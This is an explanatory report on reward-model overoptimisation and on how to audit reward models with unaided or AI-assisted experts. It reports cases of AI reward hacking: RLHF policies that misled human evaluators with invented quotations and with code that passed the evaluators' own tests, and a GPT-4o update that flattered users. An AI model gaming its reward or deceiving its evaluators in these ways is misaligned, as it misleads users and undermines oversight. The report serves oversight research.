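All of these studies use another model as the gold standard. In the two that trained proxies, that model also supplied the labels, so by definition the labels contained no systematic mistakes. The experiments therefore measure how far a proxy departs from its labeller, but not the mistakes a crowd-trained reward model can inherit from its labellers. Gao and colleagues call this omission their main limitation. They mention an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to appear to grasp a ball, because that was enough to win the evaluators' approval.

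The choice of judge can reverse which policy is preferred. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two language models compared answers from trained and untrained policies without seeing a rubric. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. On medical questions, both preferred the untrained policy, in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs respectively.

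### Repeated rounds of training

Developers can collect new labels on the optimised policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds should add *βd* log *k* to the final gold score, if *α* and *β* stay the same in every round. Each further round adds less, since log *k* rises by 0.69 from one round to two but by only 0.29 from three to four.

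Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimisation over four rounds of RLHF. Their gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. After one round, the policy's score from this model fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but after four rounds the score stayed positive even at large distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

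The team got the best results by training each new reward model on the labels from every round and restarting the policy from its original version. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, the policy didn't recover from earlier overoptimisation.

New labels help only where the labeller can recognise the error. The labels from Wolf and colleagues' gold model were always correct by that model's own standard, but lay raters might approve the same dangerous dose in every round of labelling.

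### Testing selected answers with experts

An auditor can measure overoptimisation directly by having experts judge the answers that the reward model selects:

1. Take new questions from the experts' field and have the policy write 256 answers to each.
2. Put the answers in random order. Find the reward model's favourite among the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.
3. Ask experts to compare each later favourite with the first answer blind, and to flag serious errors.
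4. Ask new lay raters to make the same comparisons.
5. For each *n*, plot the share of comparisons that the favourite wins against the KL distance.

| *n* | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL distance | 0 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 4.55 |

The plot starts at 50% because the first answer is the only candidate at *n* = 1. If the first answer is still the favourite at a larger *n*, the result is a tie and counts as half a win.

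Because each group of answers contains the previous one, the same answer often wins twice in a row, so each question needs an average of three expert comparisons instead of four. At $30 per comparison, $12,000 would pay for about 133 questions, with a margin of error of up to 8.5 points at each *n*. This sample is large enough to detect a collapse in quality, but not the slight decline from 0.83 to 0.77 in the earlier example.

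Comparisons with the first answer can also hide a decline. Even if the favourites at *n* = 16 and *n* = 256 both beat the first answer 95% of the time, experts may think the *n* = 256 favourite is worse than the *n* = 16 one. The auditor should therefore have experts compare the two favourites directly on some of the questions.

### What the shape of the curve would mean

The reward model's own score always rises with *n*. The experts' and lay raters' verdicts need not:

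| Experts' verdict | Lay raters' verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Keeps rising | Selection improves the answers, at least up to *n* = 256 |
| Rises, then levels off | Rises, then levels off | The reward model cannot tell the best answers apart, or the policy has no better ones |
| Rises, then falls | Keeps rising | High-scoring answers contain faults that lay raters miss |
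| Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | The reward model overrates answers that its raters would have rejected |
| Stays flat | Keeps rising | The score follows qualities that lay raters value and experts don't |
| Falls from the start | Keeps rising | Lay raters' mistakes outweigh what they get right in this field |

As with ordinary pairs, more labels from the same kind of rater would mainly help when both groups' verdicts fall.

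When both curves level off, experts can look for the cause by reading all 16 answers to each of a few questions and choosing the best one. If their choices are clearly better than the reward model's, the reward model is the problem. If not, a better policy would help more.

A good curve up to *n* = 256 does not show that reinforcement learning against the same reward model is safe. Best-of-*n* selection can only choose among answers that the policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make very rare kinds of answer common. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further, beyond a KL distance of 200 in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, compared with 4.55 for the best of 256. KL distance alone is not enough to compare the two methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a larger distance both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it.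 The methods looked more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy's score. An auditor should therefore also have experts judge answers from several stages of reinforcement learning, and plot these results and the best-of-*n* results against the reward model's score.

During training, developers can also use a check that takes less work. For *Doctor-R1* (2025), a system that learns to question patients, the researchers read about 50 high-scoring dialogues a day. Early in training, they caught the policy repeating empathetic statements to raise its empathy score while giving little information. This check can find faults that the reader recognises, but it has no comparison group and cannot show whether average quality is rising or falling.

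### The closest studies with experts

No published study appears to have used doctors, lawyers or professional programmers to judge a crowd-trained reward model's choices as *n* increases. The closest study is in mathematics. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) recruited five people with experience at the level of the Putnam competition or a national Olympiad to mark AI-written proofs from 0 to 7, and tested how well automated graders could select the best of up to 16 proofs.

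| Who selected from 16 proofs | Average expert mark |
|---|---|
| Automated grader that only marks proofs right or wrong | 2.48 |
| Automated grader using the full 0–7 scale | 4.14 |
| Human experts | 4.62 |

The simpler grader probably did badly in part because it gave many proofs the same mark and so could not choose between them. The better grader closed 78% of the gap between the simpler one and the experts.

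These graders were prompted language models, and the better one had reference solutions and a marking scheme for each problem. A crowd-trained reward model normally has neither. When Ma and colleagues withheld both, OpenAI's o3 overrated proofs by an average of 0.9 points and GPT-4o by 2.6. With both, o3's average error was almost zero. Newer models may depend less on these materials, but a policy can exploit any grader that overrates wrong proofs.

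In a similar radiology experiment, *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) selected from 128 AI-written reports on each image. The best selection method scored 0.357 on an automatic measure of whether the report lists the right findings, and a simpler method scored 0.308. No radiologists or other human judges assessed the selected reports, so they could contain errors that matter to a patient but that the automatic measure doesn't detect.

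### Do optimised answers fool people more often?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether optimisation makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. In one task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The team recruited 35 evaluators through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them the story and three minutes per question. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

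The reading policy was trained against two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and one from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming policy had no reward model and was instead rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, chosen to imitate the simple tests people tend to write.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct:

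| Training reward | False positive rate before training | After training | Change in evaluators' overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The increase was largest for reading, at 24.1 points, and was 18.3 points for programming. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators did not seem to be trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy.

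The trained reading policy supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and its arguments were self-contradictory less often. The trained programming policy wrote tangled programs that passed all the evaluators' own tests but failed others. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often.

### The 2026 re-examination

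*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported major bugs in the original study's code. The reward models for the reading task never received the story, so they could not check whether an argument was true. The policy received only the beginning. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model could reward a guess only for sounding convincing.

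Another sign of trouble was how often the models chose answer B. The released starting model chose it 88.5% of the time, and the policies in the re-run chose it about 98% of the time after training.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with the full story available to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

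To see how much the missing text mattered, the team shortened the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the full story explains much of the improvement. They say reward hacking had already disappeared in this version, because accuracy no longer fell as the score rose. But a policy can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate, and they did not repeat the human evaluations that could have detected this.

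The original team replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because people with little time cannot check a long text either and earlier studies had used judges who could not read the whole story. They also said that shortening texts is common in training software, and that they had never instructed the policy to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of poorly informed supervision, but the paper had presented the experiment as standard practice and had not mentioned that the reward model lacked the story.

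The human results still show that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these particular policies after training, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training has the same effect. Chandna and colleagues re-ran neither the experiment with the other reading reward model, which had the same flaw, nor the programming experiment. In the latter, the training software cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

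A reward model trained on lay raters' labels for medical questions falls between the original experiment and the corrected one. The policy may be able to answer correctly, as it could in the corrected version, but labels from raters who can't recognise the right answer give it little incentive to produce that answer. Neither experiment shows which effect would be stronger.

### OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy rollback

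OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a commercial example. In late April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

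The testers' doubts were vague. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and they did not explicitly identify sycophancy as a problem during hands-on testing. They were experienced model designers, not therapists or doctors. OpenAI published no figures and had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the user ratings.

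None of OpenAI's tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. The company said it would add such tests and would block future releases over behavioural problems even when users' responses were positive.

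## Can experts helped by AI serve as the reference standard?

An assisted expert sees an AI model's critique, suggestion or draft before giving a judgment. Assisted experts are often more accurate than unaided ones, but they also adopt some of the model's mistakes. If the reward model makes the same mistakes, auditors will count them as agreement with the expert. Auditors should therefore record each expert's unaided judgment first and treat the assisted one as a second opinion.

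### Why experts might need help

Unaided experts miss errors, as the paid reviewers in the CriticGPT study did. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), suggests showing human raters model-written critiques, but warns that raters "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model.

On some written medical cases, models already score higher than doctors. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians worked through such cases with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 helped very little, a result the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls "sobering". Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the cases with 70 clinicians. They customised GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare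 its analysis with the clinician's and list where the two disagreed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an answer, with citations, from a system built on Llama 4, and could change their own.

| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
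|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The last figure is calculated from the published counts for 736 answers. In the second trial, the difference between the assisted clinicians and the model alone was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this literature, likewise finds that AI assistance raises clinicians' average scores but does not reliably raise them above the model's own.

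An auditor who cared only about average accuracy could use the AI model alone as the standard, without the doctors, but the audit would then miss any mistake that this model shares with the reward model.

Participants in these trials made diagnoses and answered multiple-choice questions rather than choosing between two chatbot replies. There appear to be no comparable trials with lawyers or programmers.

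### How agreement can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose a reward model is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs. Experts working alone are right 85% of the time, both on the pairs the reward model gets right and on those it gets wrong. An AI assistant then suggests a choice to the experts for each pair. It is wrong on the same pairs as the reward model, so its suggestions always match the reward model's choices.

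The experts' first judgments differ from the assistant's suggestions on 290 pairs. The assistant is right on 120 of these, and the experts accept half of those suggestions, which corrects 60 mistakes. The assistant is wrong on the other 170, and the experts accept 60 of those suggestions (35%), which adds 60 mistakes.

| Out of 1,000 pairs | Experts alone | Experts with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
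| Experts right | 850 | 850 |
| Reward model right | 800 | 800 |
| Both right | 680 | 740 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 90 |
| **Experts and reward model agree** | **710** | **830** |
| Reward model's errors that the experts catch | 170 | 110 |

Measured agreement rises from 71% to 83%, although neither the experts nor the reward model has become more accurate. Every accepted AI suggestion raises agreement, whether it corrects an expert's mistake or introduces one. The audit now misses 90 of the reward model's 200 errors, up from 30.

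Checking the experts against one another would not expose the problem. Two unaided experts would agree on 74.5% of pairs, and two experts who see the same suggestions would agree on 79%. The noise ceiling formula would then put each expert's accuracy at 88% instead of 85%.

The result depends on how many errors the assistant shares with the reward model. If the assistant were still right on 800 pairs but its errors were independent of the reward model's, and experts accepted the same numbers of good and bad suggestions, agreement would stay at 71%. If the assistant repeated 60% of the reward model's errors, agreement would be 77%.

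Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured a similar effect with 410 crowd workers, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when compared with the majority labels of people who had worked alone. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when compared with the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. People who worked alone found one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, in 4 excerpts, while those who saw the suggestions found it in 19.

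The themes were a matter of interpretation, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. Domain experts might also resist suggestions more than crowd workers do. The suggestions did not save time, though assisted workers had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

### Do assistants and reward models share blind spots?

An assistant is unlikely to share all of a reward model's errors, but the two models' errors are also unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A better assistant may therefore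 make fewer errors but have a larger fraction of them in common with a good reward model.

Choosing an AI assistant from another company may not do much to prevent it from sharing the reward model's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges on 5,003 rubric judgments with human labels. Two of the judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, return numbers rather than text, as a reward model does. The others were language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the errors.

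An "error" here means a departure from the human label. Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people did on most of the graded scales, so part of the overlap in their errors may reflect a stricter reading of the rubric. An audit would have the same difficulty telling a shared convention from a shared mistake.

### How often do experts accept wrong advice?

Whether experts helped by AI can serve as the reference standard depends heavily on which cases are counted. In the dermatology trial, physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions (3%). But in the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, physicians gave up the right answer 17 times (35%). The second figure matters more for an audit, because these are the cases where assistance can hide a reward model's error.

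Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. But the physicians judged the citations themselves, so those who already doubted their answers may have been quicker to see support for the model's.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports much less harm. Accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). But the displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 observations, so there were few chances to be misled. Of those 120, 12 (10%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

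Experts can do far worse after learning to trust the system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

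Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Physicians who received sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, even though consulting ChatGPT was voluntary. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If all the harm occurred in the three flawed cases, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on those cases.

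### The tumour-cell experiment

AI assistance can improve experts' estimates on average while making some of their decisions worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained experts, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

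The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of that minimum. Of these switches, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 (about 7% of the assisted estimates) were from right to wrong.

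Anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number already seen, helps explain this. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically end up near 30%. If the true figure was 22%, the revised estimate would have crossed the approval threshold, and the expert would now approve a sample with too few tumour cells.

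Under time pressure, the weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful switches were no more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, by 28 points on average instead of 19. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

No group repeated the task without the AI, so the 7% may include some ordinary inconsistency. An expert who estimates 24% one day could easily estimate 27% two weeks later.

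### The knee X-ray study

The measured benefit of assistance also depends on whose labels count as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students without medical training look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI system's help and once without, 28 days apart. The X-rays and their labels came from a public repository, and the researchers had trained the AI on other images from the same repository.

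| Reference standard | Images | Students alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Independent radiology panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% |

The gain was statistically significant when measured against the public labels, but not against the panel in the main analysis. The panel called 23 of the 50 images indeterminate, and answering "osteoarthritis" for all of the remaining 27 would score 77.8%. The students' higher scores against the panel therefore do not mean that they were better than the public labels suggested.

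The panel is not clearly the better standard. Its one radiologist and two residents agreed poorly before discussing the images, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full five-grade scale and 0.38 on the yes-or-no question.

Baltay and colleagues say their data do not support one possible explanation for these results, that the AI had learned the public labels' mistakes and passed them on to the students. The AI matched the public label on 17 of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label (61%), and on 18 of the other 22 (82%). The choice of images mattered more. Measured against the public labels, seeing the AI's output raised accuracy by 7.7 points on the indeterminate images, where the panel saw no clear answer, and by 2.5 points on the rest. On the indeterminate images, the AI moved students towards the public label, and the scoring counted that as an improvement.

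An audit of a reward model could make the same mistake on pairs with no clear winner, so experts should record ties before they see the AI's suggestion.

### A blind first judgment and a log of changes

The most useful safeguard is to have each expert judge a pair alone and save that judgment before seeing the assistant's suggestion. This gives the auditor a set of judgments that the assistant could not have influenced. Experts can still anchor on the suggestion afterward. The physicians in the dermatology trial also answered first, and some still gave up right answers.

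The assistant must not be given the expert's first judgment either. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of sampled cases when the AI went first. It included all three in 48% when the AI had already been given the clinician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them.

Recording the expert's judgments both before and after AI help takes little effort and lets the auditor report agreement for each, which would be 71% and 83% in the example. If the gap is large, the auditor has reason to have another expert rule on the changed pairs without knowing which judgment came first. If that expert is right 85% of the time, the rulings should favour the change about 85% of the time when every change was an improvement, and about 50% when half were for the worse. Changed pairs are probably harder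 than average, so 85% may be too high.

### Planted errors and their cost

The auditor can plant errors to measure how easily the experts are misled. After the experts make their first judgments, the auditor picks some pairs on which the expert and the assistant agree and has the assistant argue for the other answer. In the example, both are right on 680 of the 710 pairs where they agree, so nearly all these reversed suggestions would be wrong. The auditor can still use the first judgments on these pairs, but has to discard the second ones and tell the experts afterwards that some suggestions were deliberately reversed.

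With $12,000 and doctors who charge $30 for a judgment, an auditor could buy 400 unaided judgments. Assuming that a second look at a pair costs half as much, and that experts disagree with the assistant and change their minds as often as in the example, the same budget would cover this design:

| Task | Pairs | Cost per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment, without help | 300 | $30 | $9,000 |
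| Second look where the assistant disagrees | 87 | $15 | $1,305 |
| Second look at a planted wrong suggestion | 30 | $15 | $450 |
| Blind ruling on each changed judgment | 36 | $30 | $1,080 |
| **Total** | | | **$11,835** |

The main drawback is losing 100 pairs, which widens the margin of error from 4.2 to 4.9 points if the reward model matches the experts 75% of the time. The 30 planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often experts accept wrong advice, with a margin of error of about 17 points. The assistant's own mistakes may also be easier or harder to reject than the planted ones.

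### Changing the assistant or what it shows

Using an assistant from another model family costs little more, but Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest it removes only some of the shared errors. An auditor can also ask several models to rate each suggestion and warn the expert when the ratings are low. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians consulted ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, averaged over three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

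Ratings of this kind can catch only errors that the rating models can detect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a related check that looks for cases where a model outputs both a claim and its negation, one of which must be false. The check misses an error that several models share if each model is consistent about it.

The assistant can also show evidence without giving a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. On sentences where the AI fact-checker had low confidence, workers who saw its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help. This evidence helped when the AI's own verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts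 did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

The researchers then used the AI's verdicts on sentences where its confidence was high and gave the rest to workers with the evidence. Together they were right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. In a later round, however, the evidence did not significantly help more practised workers, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Professionals might gain even less from evidence they already know how to find.

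Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes dividing the work differently. The expert first reads some answers, highlights or notes the information that matters, and marks each point as essential, desirable or something to avoid. A language model then tidies the wording and looks for those points in all the answers. The model cannot add criteria, so it cannot steer the expert's view of what matters, though it can still misread an answer. The expert has to spend time writing the criteria, and the paper presents a prototype without testing whether it makes judgments more accurate.

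### Outcomes that need no judge

An auditor can check some answers without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by running a program, counting the tumour cells in an image instead of estimating them, or looking up a quoted statute. Neither the reward model nor the assistant can influence the result, as long as neither wrote the test.

Writing tests for a task costs more than judging one pair, but the tests are cheap to reuse. If a programmer who charges $150 an hour needs 30 minutes to write them, they cost $75, compared with $30 for one judgment. The same tests can check every program written for that task, including all 256 candidates in a best-of-*n* audit. However, the tests still miss any fault that their author did not think of.

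Medicine and law have fewer such outcomes. A later biopsy can show whether a growth was cancerous, but not whether a chatbot should have told the patient to wait a week before seeing a doctor. A court ruling shows who won, but a lawyer can give sound advice and still lose. For questions like these, experts' unaided first judgments remain the best available standard, even though experts working alone will miss some errors.
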